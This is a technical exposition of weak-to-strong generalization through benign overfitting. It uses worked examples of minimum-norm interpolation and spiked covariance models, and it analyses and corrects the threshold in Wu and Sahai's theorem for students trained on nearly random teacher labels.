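# Benign overfitting to weak labels in overparameterized student models

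## Weak labels, exact fitting and benign overfitting

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a student model, trained only on labels from a teacher model, predicts the truth more accurately than the teacher. The teacher's labels are called weak labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, after experiments in which small language models labelled the training data for large ones.

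A large student is usually overparameterized, meaning that it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. It can therefore fit any labels exactly, including wrong ones, which statisticians call interpolation. A student that interpolates weak labels reproduces every mistake its teacher made on the training set. In some mathematical models, it also makes the same mistakes on new data. In others, it becomes far more accurate than its teacher or falls to random guessing. Most of the tools for telling these cases apart come from the study of benign overfitting, in which models fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well.

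### The two-stage procedure

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, formalize the procedure for mathematical analysis. The teacher trains on n inputs with true labels, then predicts labels for m new unlabelled inputs. Usually m is much larger than n, because unlabelled data are easier to obtain. The student trains only on those m inputs and the teacher's predictions, so it never sees a true label. Both models are then evaluated on further new inputs to see which makes fewer errors relative to the true labels.

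The second stage needs new inputs because a teacher that interpolates its own n true labels makes errors only on inputs it wasn't trained on. The two models also represent the same inputs with different features, the numerical descriptions each bases its predictions on. In a language model, these features would come from pretraining, and the student's are supposed to be better.

### Minimum-norm interpolation

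The simplest student is linear. Put the training inputs in a matrix X, with one row per example and one column per feature, and the labels in a vector y. The student has a weight for each feature, collected in a vector f, and its output on an input x is the weighted sum of the features. With more columns than rows, infinitely many choices of f satisfy Xf = y. Minimum-norm interpolation picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which has an explicit formula:

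f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Here XXᵀ is the square table of inner products between training inputs.

Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the labels exactly, without any added constraint on their size, if f starts at zero. The gradient of the squared training error is Xᵀ(Xf − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every step adds another such sum, so f always has the form Xᵀa for some vector a. An exact fit then requires XXᵀa = y, whose only solution gives the formula above. Any other exact fit differs from this one by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, which makes the weights larger without changing any training prediction.

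The formula also covers some classifiers trained with other loss functions. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the usual classification loss, converges in direction to the support vector machine, the separator with the widest margin around the training points. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that, with enough overparameterization, this separator is the minimum-norm interpolator of the ±1 labels.

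### A wrong label that does no harm

A calculation that simplifies the setting of Muthukumar and colleagues shows how a model can fit wrong labels with little loss of accuracy on new inputs. The training set has 100 examples. Each input has one true feature, with variance 1,000, whose sign is the correct label. It also has a million junk features, each with variance 1, that are unrelated to the label. All the features are independent and Gaussian with mean zero.

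Each diagonal entry of XXᵀ is the sum of about a million squares, which is roughly d = 1,000,000. Each off-diagonal entry is the sum of a million products with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave around 1,000. So XXᵀ is close to d times the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to f ≈ Xᵀy/d. The weight of a feature is then its value times the label, summed over the 100 examples and divided by a million.

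The products for the true feature are all positive because the label is the sign of that feature. Their average is √(2/π) × √1,000, or about 25.2, so their sum is about 2,520 and the weight is about 0.0025. The true feature of a new input has a typical size of √1,000, or about 31.6, so it changes the student's output by about 0.08.

For a junk feature, the 100 products have random signs and add up to about 10, which makes the weight about 0.00001. On a new input, the contributions from the million junk weights also have random signs, so they add up to about √1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01.

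The signal-to-junk ratio is therefore close to 8. Divide the output by the size of its junk part and it becomes ratio × u + v, where u (the rescaled true feature) and v are independent standard Gaussians. The prediction is wrong when v/u falls below minus the ratio. Since v/u follows the Cauchy distribution, the accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(ratio)/π

which for a ratio of 8 is about 96%. Treating XXᵀ as a multiple of the identity ignores the true feature's own share of it, which is about a tenth as large. Putting that share back lowers the ratio to 7.7 and leaves the accuracy at about 96%.

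If 30 of the 100 labels are flipped at random, 70 of the true feature's products stay positive and 30 turn negative, so its weight shrinks to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times its previous size. The junk weights keep their size, since a sum of random signs is as large after the flips as before. The ratio drops to about 3.2 and the accuracy to about 90%. With 100 examples, the ratio varies by about 1 either way between draws, so most draws give an accuracy between 87% and 92%. The student fits all 30 wrong labels, so when scored against the true labels it gets 70% on its training inputs, compared with about 90% on new inputs.

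The junk features make this possible. At a training input, each junk value is multiplied by a weight that it helped to create, which produces a square. The million squares, summed and divided by a million, move the output a full unit towards the training label, while the true feature contributes only about 0.03. At any other input, the junk values are unrelated to the weights, and their total effect is 0.01. Memorizing a label therefore changes the output a hundred times more at the memorized point than at a typical new one, while what the student has learned about the true feature applies at every input.

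### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Not every interpolating model overfits benignly. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) classified overfitting by what happens to the error on new inputs as the number of training examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest value any predictor could reach. It is tempered if the error settles above that value but the model is still useful, and catastrophic if the error grows without bound in regression or reaches the level of random guessing in classification. Copying the label of the nearest training example is a classic tempered method.

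Mallinar and colleagues found that standard deep networks are tempered as well. They trained a large image classifier to tell animals from vehicles, with some of the labels flipped, until it fitted every label. As they added images, its test error levelled off above zero, and at a higher level when more labels were flipped. When they stopped training early, the networks were benign.

Newer experiments suggest that stopping early does not always help. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. Small or shallow networks got worse at classifying cats and dogs as they memorized the cars. Larger and deeper ones reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every car's random label, and got only slightly worse with further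 training. Exact fitting therefore need not give a higher test error than stopping sooner. But this does not show that the overfitting is benign, because the lowest error in a training run can still be higher than the best possible error.

The same paper shows why in a solvable model, a fixed-kernel method (a linear predictor on a fixed, possibly infinite, list of features). The nonlinear part of the kernel adds a multiple of the identity to the table of inner products, as the million junk features do above. If this multiple is too small, fitting the random labels eventually increases the error, and early stopping helps. If it is too large, the error falls until the end of training but ends higher than necessary. At one value in between, the interpolating predictor achieves the lowest error possible with any kernel in the family and any stopping time.

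### When the junk is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which data allow the benign case for minimum-norm interpolation with noisy real-valued labels. The answer depends on the covariance spectrum, the list of variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the data along their principal directions. Two quantities measure how many directions effectively remain after setting aside the k largest:

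r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k)

If all the remaining variances are equal, both are simply the number of remaining directions. If a few dominate, both are much smaller. Let n be the number of training labels and k* the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. Then the damage from label noise is, up to constant factors, the noise variance times

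k*/n + n/R_{k*}

With the largest variance scaled to 1, overfitting is benign when both of these terms and r₀/n tend to zero. The condition on r₀ keeps the total variance small enough that minimum-norm interpolation does not shrink the true weights. The conditions on k* and R ensure that there are few important directions and very many unimportant ones, so the fitted noise can spread across the unimportant directions with little effect on predictions. Bartlett and colleagues also showed that the conditions are necessary, apart from a logarithmic factor in the one on r₀.

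The conditions for benign overfitting are simpler when all the junk features have equal variance. For a small set of signal features with variances near 1, Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, require the total junk variance to be much smaller than the number of training labels, and that number to be much smaller than the number of junk features. They also show that if the student minimizes the sum of absolute weights instead of the sum of squared weights, and the features take the values plus and minus a constant at random, its excess error can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Optimizers other than gradient descent, such as Adam, tend towards solutions that minimize other norms, so the results for linear students do not automatically cover them.

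The worked example fails the condition on r₀, which is about 1,000, ten times the number of labels. The effective rank R is at least 500,000 against 100 labels, which is enough to control the noise, but the student recovers the signal poorly. The part of its output that followed the true feature had size 0.08, while the labels were ±1. This is a bad failure in regression, where outputs have to be the right size.

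A student can classify accurately even when its output greatly understates the true signal. Muthukumar and colleagues split a trained predictor's output into survival, the fraction of the true signal that remains, and contamination, the size of everything else. In regression the squared error is (1 − survival)² + contamination², which can approach zero only if survival approaches 1. Classification accuracy depends only on the ratio of survival to contamination, because shrinking an output does not change its sign. If the labels in the example were the true feature, scaled to variance 1, the student would have a squared error of about 0.83, little better than the 1.00 of a predictor that always outputs zero. When the labels are only the signs of that feature, the student classifies 96% of new inputs correctly.

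Their theorem gives a threshold for each task. Suppose the favored features, the few high-variance features that include the true one, have λ times the variance of the junk features. With n labels and d junk features, regression succeeds when λ is much larger than d/n, while classification only needs λ to be much larger than √(d/n). In the example these thresholds are 10,000 and 100, and the true feature's variance of 1,000 lies between them. Random label flips don't change either threshold as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

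Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, computed the exact regression error for data with one strong direction, the spike, and equal variance in all other directions. As the number of features per label, c, grows without limit, a spike of fixed strength gives tempered overfitting. Overfitting is catastrophic if the spike strengthens with c but more slowly than c², and benign if it strengthens faster than c² and the target lies along the spike. The error grows in the catastrophic range largely because the target itself grows with the spike. Dividing their formula by the target's variance leaves an unexplained fraction of about (c/(c+γ))², where γ is the spike's strength relative to the variance in the other directions, and this fraction falls steadily as γ rises. The contribution of label noise goes to zero throughout. The growing error in the catastrophic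 range comes from the part of the target that the shrunken predictor misses, which a classifier could tolerate.

In low dimensions, exact fitting does cause harm, and the harm comes from the label noise. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, studied smooth functions that pass through every noisy label when the number of input dimensions is fixed. For a range of smoothness levels, they proved that if such a function's norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, its excess error stays above a fixed constant however many examples there are. This is because a smooth function that passes through a wrong label must also be wrong in a neighbourhood of that point. More data make these neighbourhoods smaller but more numerous, and their total volume does not shrink. The worked example avoids this because, with a million junk directions,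 a new input is practically never near an old one.

Small weights therefore do not guarantee good predictions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object to explanations that treat a low norm as a kind of simplicity and then attribute good predictions to that simplicity, when no theorem connects the two in general. The example supports their objection. If the correct label is the sign of one of the junk features instead of the strong one, the minimum-norm student still fits all 100 labels with weights of almost the same total size, but its accuracy is barely above 50%. Minimum-norm interpolation helps when the correct label depends on directions in which the data vary a lot, and hurts when it does not.

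### Why weak labels are harder than random flips

In everything so far, the wrong labels were random and unrelated to the inputs. A teacher's label, however, is a fixed function of the input, so similar inputs get similar mistakes, and a student with good enough features may be able to represent that function exactly. Wu and Sahai require their student to have this ability, to exclude the easy case in which the teacher's errors are only noise to the student.

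The worked example extends to such a teacher. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, as with the random flips, but now because its score mixes the true feature with one irrelevant feature, in proportions of 0.73 to 1 after scaling both to variance 1. Suppose also that the irrelevant feature has variance 1,000 in the student's inputs, like the true one. The true feature then contributes about 0.047 to the student's output and the irrelevant one about 0.065, with the usual 0.01 of junk. The ratio of the true feature's contribution to everything else is 0.72, so the student reproduces the teacher's mixture almost exactly and is also right 70% of the time. More labels would not help, because they strengthen both features alike and bring the student closer to the teacher's mixture.

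If the irrelevant feature is instead one of the million with variance 1, the student gives it hardly any weight, the ratio is about 4.7 and the accuracy is about 93%. That is better than with random flips, because this teacher errs mostly where the true feature is near zero, and those examples have little influence on the student. The student could represent the teacher perfectly in both cases. Whether it learns the teacher's mistake depends on how prominent the mistake is among the student's features. Wu and Sahai proved a theorem based on this dependence for almost random teachers.

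Burns and colleagues saw the contrast in a synthetic test on science questions. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a model from the GPT-4 family computed for each question. The teachers used only the first few features and the student used all of them, so the student could imitate any teacher exactly. The student improved little on its teachers, and it agreed with them on new questions far more often than the teachers were right. When the labels were equally accurate but had randomly placed errors, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a mixed test, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student roughly matched the teacher's accuracy without the flips, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. The classifiers had a light penalty on their weights, so the test concerns the structure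 of the errors more than exact fitting.

### Disagreement on new inputs

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connected a student's improvement to how far it departs from its teacher. They call the average squared difference between the two models' outputs on new inputs the misfit. Their student chooses, from a convex set of functions that contains the truth, the one closest to the teacher over the whole distribution of inputs. For such a student,

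student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where both errors are average squared differences from the truth. The proof is Pythagoras' theorem. The student is the projection of the teacher onto the set, so the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, and the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. If the set consists of all linear functions of the student's features, the angle is exactly right and the gain equals the misfit. A student of this kind that never departs from its teacher gains nothing.

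With hard labels, a student can be more accurate than its teacher only if it sometimes disagrees with it, because two classifiers that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. If the student is right on 93% of new inputs and the teacher on 70%, they must disagree on at least 23%. The student in the example does this even though it agrees with the teacher on all 100 training inputs, because the junk features make its output match the weak label there. Zero training error therefore does not show whether a student copies its teacher on new inputs.

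The misfit theorem does not explain why an interpolating student disagrees with its teacher. If the student's set of functions includes the teacher's, the closest function to the teacher is the teacher itself, so misfit and gain are both zero. Charikar and colleagues also give a finite-sample version, but its error terms grow with the complexity of the student's set of functions and need not be small when that set can fit any labels. Any gain has to come from two things the theorem leaves out, the limited number of weak labels and the way minimum-norm interpolation chooses among the functions that fit them. Suppose the teacher's labels are real-valued scores that are linear in the student's features. Once there are as many labels as features, generally only the teacher's own weights fit them exactly. With fewer labels, other weights also fit, so the student can differ from the teacher.

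## A classifier taught by almost random labels

Wu and Sahai proved that a student can approach perfect accuracy when its teacher is barely better than a coin flip. Their student fits every weak label by minimum-norm interpolation, and its accuracy ends up near 100% or near 50% depending on how many weak labels it gets.

### Two levels of variance

The features are Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariance spectrum has only two levels. This is a form of the spiked covariance model that Muthukumar and colleagues had used earlier, under the name bi-level ensemble. Its size depends on n, the number of true labels the teacher trains on, and its shape on three exponents:

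- The number of features is d = nᵖ, with p > 1.
- The number of favored features is s = nʳ, with 0 ≤ r < 1.
- The favored features together hold a fraction a = n^(−q) of the total variance, with 0 < q < p − r.

The total variance is scaled to d, so each favored feature has variance ad/s = n^(p−q−r) and every other feature has variance close to 1. The condition q < p − r makes the favored variance the larger of the two. Raising q shrinks the favored features' total share of the variance, and raising r divides that share among more features, so either change makes each favored feature less prominent.

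The exponents matter because the theorem is about limits. Setting r = 0.5 describes a sequence of data sets, in which 10,000 labels go with 100 favored features, a million labels go with 1,000, and so on. An accuracy of 100% in the theorem means that the model's accuracy tends to 100% as n grows with the exponents fixed.

For a model trained on n true labels, the classification threshold of Muthukumar and colleagues becomes a condition on these exponents. The favored variance had to be much larger than √(d/n), which is n^((p−1)/2). Since the favored variance is n^(p−q−r), the condition is

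τ = p + 1 − 2(q + r) > 0

We can call this number τ the model's margin. When a model is trained on n true labels, its accuracy tends to 100% if the margin is positive and 50% if it is negative. The formula applies when q + r > 1, where interpolation shrinks the true signal too much for regression to work. If q + r < 1, the favored features are so prominent that regression succeeds and classification is easy.

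### How the two models are related

The true label is the sign of a single feature that is favored in both models. The teacher has its own exponents, p_weak, q_weak and r_weak. Its favored features are a subset of the student's favored features, and its remaining features are a subset of the student's remaining ones. The shared features differ only in scale, with the favored ones standing out less in the teacher.

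Because the teacher's features are a subset of the student's, the student could imitate the teacher perfectly. It could copy the teacher's weight for each shared feature, correct it for the difference in scale, and set all its other weights to zero.

Training follows the two-stage procedure, and both models interpolate their labels. The teacher predicts +1 or −1 for m = nᵘ new inputs, where u > 1. Training the student on the teacher's real-valued scores instead of their signs would change constants in the analysis but none of the conditions.

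### The theorem

Under suitable exponents, three things hold together. The teacher's accuracy tends to 50%, the student can represent the teacher exactly, and the student's accuracy tends to 100%. The published condition for the student's success is

u > q_weak + r_weak − min{1 − r, τ_strong}

where τ_strong = p + 1 − 2(q + r) is the margin the student's features would have with n true labels. If u is below this threshold, according to the theorem, the student's accuracy tends to 50%.

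If the favored features are less prominent for the teacher, q_weak + r_weak is larger and the student needs more labels. The minimum in the formula reflects two kinds of contamination in the student's output. The term 1 − r measures how well the true feature can outweigh the other favored features, and τ_strong measures how well it can outweigh the many low-variance ones. Only the smaller of these terms affects how many labels the student needs.

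Four further conditions apply:

- The teacher's features must satisfy q_weak + r_weak > 1.
- The teacher's margin, τ_weak = p_weak + 1 − 2(q_weak + r_weak), must be negative. Otherwise the teacher itself tends to 100%.
- The number of weak labels must satisfy u < q + r.
- It must also satisfy u < (p + 1 + q + r − q_weak − r_weak)/2.

Wu and Sahai impose the last limit for technical reasons, though they believe it is essentially tight. If τ_strong is the smaller term in the minimum, the threshold lies below both upper limits exactly when q + r + q_weak + r_weak < p + 1.

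The theorem does not cover a student with more weak labels than these limits allow. It also has no phase in which the student imitates a useful teacher, the failure that Burns and colleagues saw in language models. Wu and Sahai expect imitation once there are many more weak labels than features, when the student is no longer overparameterized. They also expect it in some overparameterized students if the spectrum has a third, intermediate level of variance.

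### An example with 10,000 true labels

With strong exponents (p, q, r) = (1.6, 0.7, 0.5), weak exponents (1.32, 0.8, 0.5) and n = 10,000, the student has about 2.5 million features and the teacher about 190,000. Both have the same 100 favored features. A favored feature has about 40 times the variance of an ordinary one in the student, but only 1.2 times in the teacher.

| Condition | In the example |
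|---|---|
| Student's spectrum: q < p − r | 0.7 < 1.1 |
| Teacher's spectrum: q_weak < p_weak − r_weak | 0.8 < 0.82 |
| q_weak + r_weak > 1 | 1.3 > 1 |
| Teacher fails: τ_weak < 0 | −0.28 < 0 |
| Enough weak labels | u > 1.3 − min{0.5, 0.2} = 1.1 |
| First upper limit | u < 1.2 |
| Second upper limit | u < 1.25 |

The theorem therefore promises success for u between 1.1 and 1.2, or between about 25,000 and 63,000 weak labels.

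These results hold in the limit, and at n = 10,000 the models are still far from it. We can estimate each model's survival and contamination as in the earlier example with a million junk features, with the favored features' share of XXᵀ included. This gives the teacher an accuracy of about 57%. The accuracies of the student and of the same model trained on equally many true labels are roughly as follows.

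| Number of labels | Weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61% | 84% |
| 25,000 | 64% | 89% |
| 63,000 | 66% | 91% |
| 250,000 | 63% | 90% |

The student is more accurate than its teacher in every row, including the first, where u = 1 is below the threshold. The threshold only separates values of u for which the accuracy would eventually rise with n from those for which it would eventually fall, so nothing abrupt happens at 25,000 labels.

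The student's accuracy rises extremely slowly. With u fixed at 1.15, the ratio of survival to contamination grows like n^0.035. The student would reach 90% accuracy only at around n = 10²⁰, when the teacher would be right about 50.04% of the time. Exponents further from the edges of the allowed region give faster growth, but the example shows that the limits of 50% for the teacher and 100% for the student can be poor guides to accuracy on a data set of ordinary size.

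In the last row of the table, which lies outside the theorem's range, more weak labels make the student worse. At around 63,000 labels, the favored features begin to dominate the student's fit, so the true feature's part of the output starts to level off, while the junk part keeps growing roughly with the square root of the number of labels.

### Using the true labels directly

In this example there is little reason to use a teacher. If the strong model trained on the teacher's 10,000 true labels, it would be right about 84% of the time, far more often than any of the students trained on weak labels. Its margin is 0.2, so its accuracy also tends to 100%. The threshold for a strong model trained on true labels is u = 2(q + r) − p, which is 0.8 here, or about 1,600 labels.

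With other exponents, the teacher is useful. Wu and Sahai point out that the strong model can fail on the n true labels and still succeed on the weak ones. One such case has strong exponents (2, 1.1, 0.5) and weak exponents (1.4, 0.8, 0.5). Both margins are −0.2, so neither model learns to classify from n true labels. The published threshold for success with weak labels is u = 1.5, and the covered range ends at u = 1.6. With n = 10,000, these values correspond to 1 million and 2.5 million weak labels.

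In this second case, all the information about the labels still comes from the original 10,000. The additional inputs show only how the features vary. The student gains from them because minimum-norm interpolation favors high-variance features, and the true feature is one of those.

The comparison changes again when there are many classes. If there are nᵗ classes and each true label marks only the correct one, a strong model trained on n such labels fails when t exceeds min{1 − r, τ_strong}, because each class has too few positive examples. Wu and Sahai also studied weak labels that mark every class separately as positive or negative. They proved that training on these labels succeeds under the same conditions as in the two-class problem, and argued that the student's scores can then be used to pick a single class. In some cases this works even though training on the same number of true one-class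 labels would fail. The weak labels are less accurate, but they mark each input as positive for many classes instead of one.

### Principal component analysis

If the student needs the new inputs only to learn which directions vary most, a simpler method might work. Principal component analysis estimates the high-variance directions from unlabelled inputs. If it found the s favored directions, a model could learn from the n true labels using only those s features, which would be easy because s is much smaller than n.

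Wu and Sahai observe that principal component analysis cannot recover the favored directions when u < q + r, which is one of the theorem's conditions. There are so many other features that random variation among them makes the estimated directions nearly perpendicular to the real ones as n grows.

This comparison is weaker than it first appears, because a student can succeed without recovering the true direction either. In the earlier example with a million junk features, the student's weights pointed mostly away from the true feature, yet it classified 96% of new inputs correctly because the true feature's large variance made up for its small weight. A classifier built on badly estimated principal directions could benefit in the same way, so failing to recover the directions does not by itself show that it would predict badly.

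The failure is also far from complete at moderate sizes. In the example with 2.5 million features, the directions that principal component analysis finds from 50,000 inputs have a squared overlap of about 40% with the favored ones, according to the standard formula for spiked data.

### Is the threshold in the right place?

The published threshold has an odd feature. It does not contain p_weak, although the teacher's accuracy depends on p_weak through the margin τ_weak.

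The problem appears when the teacher has a positive margin, which the theorem's conditions on the student's training allow even though such a teacher's accuracy tends to 100%. Take strong exponents (2, 0.9, 0.5), weak exponents (1.9, 0.9, 0.5) and u = 1.1, which give the teacher a margin of 0.1. With entirely correct labels, the strong model would succeed for any u above 0.8. However, the published threshold is 1.2, which implies that a student trained on this teacher's almost perfect labels would do no better than guessing.

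The likely cause is the way the analysis measures what the teacher has learned. It uses the teacher's weight on the true feature, but the teacher's label depends on the weight multiplied by the feature's value. Putting in the product changes the threshold for a teacher that tends to 50% to

u > 2(q_weak + r_weak) − p_weak − min{1 − r, τ_strong}

The corrected threshold is always lower than the published one, because the teacher's spectrum requires q_weak + r_weak < p_weak. Students therefore still succeed above the published threshold, so the main result holds, but they do not fail everywhere below it. In the example with 10,000 true labels, the correction is small, lowering the threshold from 1.1 to 1.08, or from about 25,000 weak labels to about 21,000.

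The correction matters more for Wu and Sahai's remark about self-training. They conclude from their threshold that a failing model cannot improve by labelling new inputs for a copy of itself. If both models have exponents (2, 1.1, 0.5), the published threshold is 1.8, which is above the upper limit of 1.5, but the corrected threshold is 1.4. A student with the same features as its teacher would then succeed for u between 1.4 and 1.5, simply because it trains on more inputs.

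### Simulations with 50 true labels

Wu and Sahai also simulated the procedure with only 50 true labels. They tried five values of u from 1 to 1.3, which correspond to 50 to about 160 weak labels. For each choice of exponents, they trained 8 teachers and 16 students per teacher, and tested every model on 100 new inputs. For comparison, they trained the strong model on as many true labels as the student had weak ones.

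The teachers' accuracy was close to chance. The students' accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels instead of jumping from 50% to 100%, which Wu and Sahai explain by the small size of n. The strong models trained on true labels did better than both the teachers and the students in every setting.

With only 50 weak labels, the large-sample formulas give rough estimates. In one setting where the theorem predicts success, the strong exponents are (2, 0.6, 0.6) and the weak exponents are (1.4, 0.9, 0.5). The formulas give the teacher about 61% and the student about 64% with 50 weak labels, and the student reaches 68% with 160. If the strong exponents are instead (1.5, 0.6, 0.8), for which the theorem predicts failure, the student gets between 55% and 57%. At n = 50, the student should therefore score slightly above its teacher in the success phase and slightly below it in the failure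 phase.

The simulations support this broad division, but they test the exact conditions only loosely. In the first setting, the theorem covers only u between 1 and 1.2, so the two largest values of u fall outside its range. The figure captions also mistakenly list the same set of exponents for both a predicted success and a predicted failure. Most of the simulated teachers have p_weak = q_weak + r_weak, which the definition of the spectrum excludes. The favored features of such a teacher have practically the same variance as its other features. The published and corrected thresholds then coincide, so these runs cannot show which is right.

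A second student in the simulations averaged the inputs that shared a label instead of fitting its labels exactly. This approximates the first few steps of gradient descent, and it was considerably more accurate than interpolation. The example with 10,000 true labels shows the same advantage. If the student there adds up its inputs, each multiplied by its weak label, its estimated accuracy is 69% with 25,000 labels, 76% with 63,000 and 85% with 250,000. The corresponding estimates for exact fitting are 64%, 66% and 63%.

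Interpolation and averaging would give the same predictions if XXᵀ were a multiple of the identity, and under the theorem's conditions it gets closer to such a multiple as n grows. At finite sizes, XXᵀ also contains a contribution from the favored features. Interpolation, unlike averaging, corrects for this contribution, and the correction shrinks the weights of the favored features, including the true one. The overfitting in this theorem is therefore benign in the limit, but it lowers the student's accuracy at the sizes simulated.

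## Why the signal survives, and what the result assumes

Minimum-norm interpolation favors high-variance features. A nearly useless teacher's labels contain a little signal and a lot of error. In Wu and Sahai's model, the signal lies along one of the student's high-variance directions, while the error lies mostly across a huge number of low-variance ones. A rough calculation, adapted from an appendix to their paper, recovers both terms of the theorem's threshold and shows where the published threshold is wrong.

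### From survival and contamination to accuracy

Write each feature as its standard deviation times a standard Gaussian, so that feature j is √λⱼ gⱼ, and let the true label be the sign of g₁. If the student has weights fⱼ, its output on a new input is

f₁√λ₁ g₁ + (the sum of fⱼ√λⱼ gⱼ over all other features) = S g₁ + C h

S is the survival and C is the contamination, where C² is the sum of fⱼ²λⱼ over all features except the first. The variable h is another standard Gaussian, independent of g₁.

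This has the same form as the student's output in the first worked example, so the accuracy is again

1/2 + arctan(S/C)/π

Muthukumar and colleagues proved this formula for any linear classifier on Gaussian features, whether or not it interpolates. When S/C is large, the error is about C/(πS), so increasing the ratio tenfold cuts the error to about a tenth.

### The ratio with true labels

Suppose the student has m true labels, d features and s favored features of variance λ, and that all other features have variance 1. If XXᵀ is close to d times the identity, each weight is the feature's value times the label, summed over the training set and divided by d. This gives the output three main parts:

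- The true feature always agrees in sign with the label, so its m products add up, and S = √(2/π) mλ/d.
- The other favored features have products with random signs, which add up only to about √m. Together they contribute λ√(sm)/d.
- The ordinary features also have random signs, and together they contribute √(m/d).

Dividing the first part by the other two shows that, up to constants, S/C is the smaller of √(m/s) and λ√(m/d). With m = n and λ = n^(p−q−r), these equal n^((1−r)/2) and n^(τ/2), where τ = p + 1 − 2(q + r) is the margin. The theorem's min{1 − r, τ_strong} comes from these two exponents.

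In the main text, however, Wu and Sahai give the ratio for true labels as n^τ. Their appendix gives n^(τ/2), capped at n^((1−r)/2), which matches the calculation above. Halving the exponent doesn't change its sign, so the thresholds stay the same, but learning is much slower than the main-text formula implies. With a margin of 0.2, as in the earlier example with 10,000 true labels, making errors ten times rarer takes 10¹⁰ times as many labels, not 10⁵.

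The approximation for XXᵀ requires that the ordinary features far outnumber the labels, so that their random inner products stay small compared with d. It also requires that the favored features' share of XXᵀ, which is about λm along each favored direction, be small compared with d. This second requirement is the theorem's condition u < q + r. When u exceeds q + r, interpolation starts to shrink the true feature's part of the output.

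### The ratio with weak labels

The teacher's score, scaled to variance 1, is also a weighted sum of the gⱼ, with weight ρⱼ on gⱼ. The weight on g₁, written ρ, is the teacher's overlap with the truth, meaning the correlation between its score and the true feature. The teacher's accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The teacher in the 10,000-label example is right about 57% of the time, so its ρ is about 0.21.

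When the student trains on the signs of this score, the average product of gⱼ and the label is √(2/π) ρⱼ. Feature j therefore receives a systematic contribution of √(2/π) ρⱼ mλⱼ/d, on top of the chance correlations that also occur with true labels. In the example, with 25,000 weak labels and λ about 40, the contributions are as follows.

| Part | Size in the teacher's score | Size in the student's output |
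|---|---|---|
| True feature | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| Teacher's mistakes on ordinary features | 0.98 | 0.008 |
| Teacher's mistakes on other favored features | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| Chance correlations with other favored features | – | 0.025 |
| Chance correlations with ordinary features | – | 0.100 |

In the teacher's score, the mistakes on ordinary features are more than four times as large as the true feature's part, but in the student's output the true feature's part is almost nine times as large as those mistakes. The factor of 40 between the two variances causes this reversal. The student's main limitation is the side effect of memorizing 25,000 labels, shown in the last row. This side effect grows only like √m, while the true feature's part grows like m.

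The table implies an accuracy of about 69%, the same as the earlier estimate for averaging. With exact fitting, accuracy falls to 64% because the favored features make up part of XXᵀ.

Apart from constants, the new ratio is ρ times the old one, so a student needs about 1/ρ² times as many weak labels as true labels to reach the same ratio. In this example, that is about 22 times as many. As in the first worked example, random label flips do more damage than a teacher of this kind. At the same accuracy A, flips multiply the survival by 2A − 1, while the teacher multiplies it by sin(π(A − 1/2)), which is more than 1.5 times as large when A is near 50%.

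The estimate is harder to prove for weak labels than for true labels, because weak labels depend on all the teacher's features. Earlier proofs about benign overfitting in classification assumed that labels depend on a single feature. Wu and Sahai used an exact formula for the inverse of XXᵀ to separate the favored features from the rest, and bounded the remaining error terms.

### Measuring the teacher's direction

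The threshold now depends only on ρ. The teacher trained on n true labels, so its own ratio of survival to contamination follows from the previous formula. When its margin τ_weak is negative, ρ² is about n^(τ_weak). Requiring the student's ratio to grow with n then gives

u > 1 − τ_weak − min{1 − r, τ_strong}

which is the corrected threshold from before, written in terms of the margin.

The published threshold instead matches a squared overlap of n^(1 − q_weak − r_weak). Wu and Sahai get this overlap from the teacher's raw weights, without multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation √λⱼ.

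In the first worked example, with 100 labels and a million junk features, the true feature's weight was about 0.0025 and the junk weights had a combined length of about 0.01. Multiplying the true feature's weight by its standard deviation of 31.6 gives the actual ratio of 8 and an accuracy of 96%. Leaving out the standard deviation would incorrectly give a ratio of 0.25 and an accuracy of 58%.

The published threshold therefore overstates the number of weak labels needed by a factor of n^(p_weak − q_weak − r_weak), which is the variance of the teacher's favored features. The theorem wrongly predicts failure when the number of weak labels is between the number actually needed and the published threshold.

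### A model that teaches itself

The corrected threshold also allows self-training, as the earlier example with exponents (2, 1.1, 0.5) showed. In general, a model that fails on n true labels can still teach a copy of itself to succeed, given enough new inputs, whenever

(p + 1)/2 < q + r < (2p + 1)/3

With 100 true labels, one favored feature with variance 400, and 100 million ordinary features, a trained model is right about 60% of the time. If it then labels 50,000 new inputs, a copy trained on those labels is right about 84% of the time. These numbers correspond to p = 4 and q + r = 2.7. At those values, the published threshold would require about 1.6 million weak labels, more than the theorem's upper limits allow.

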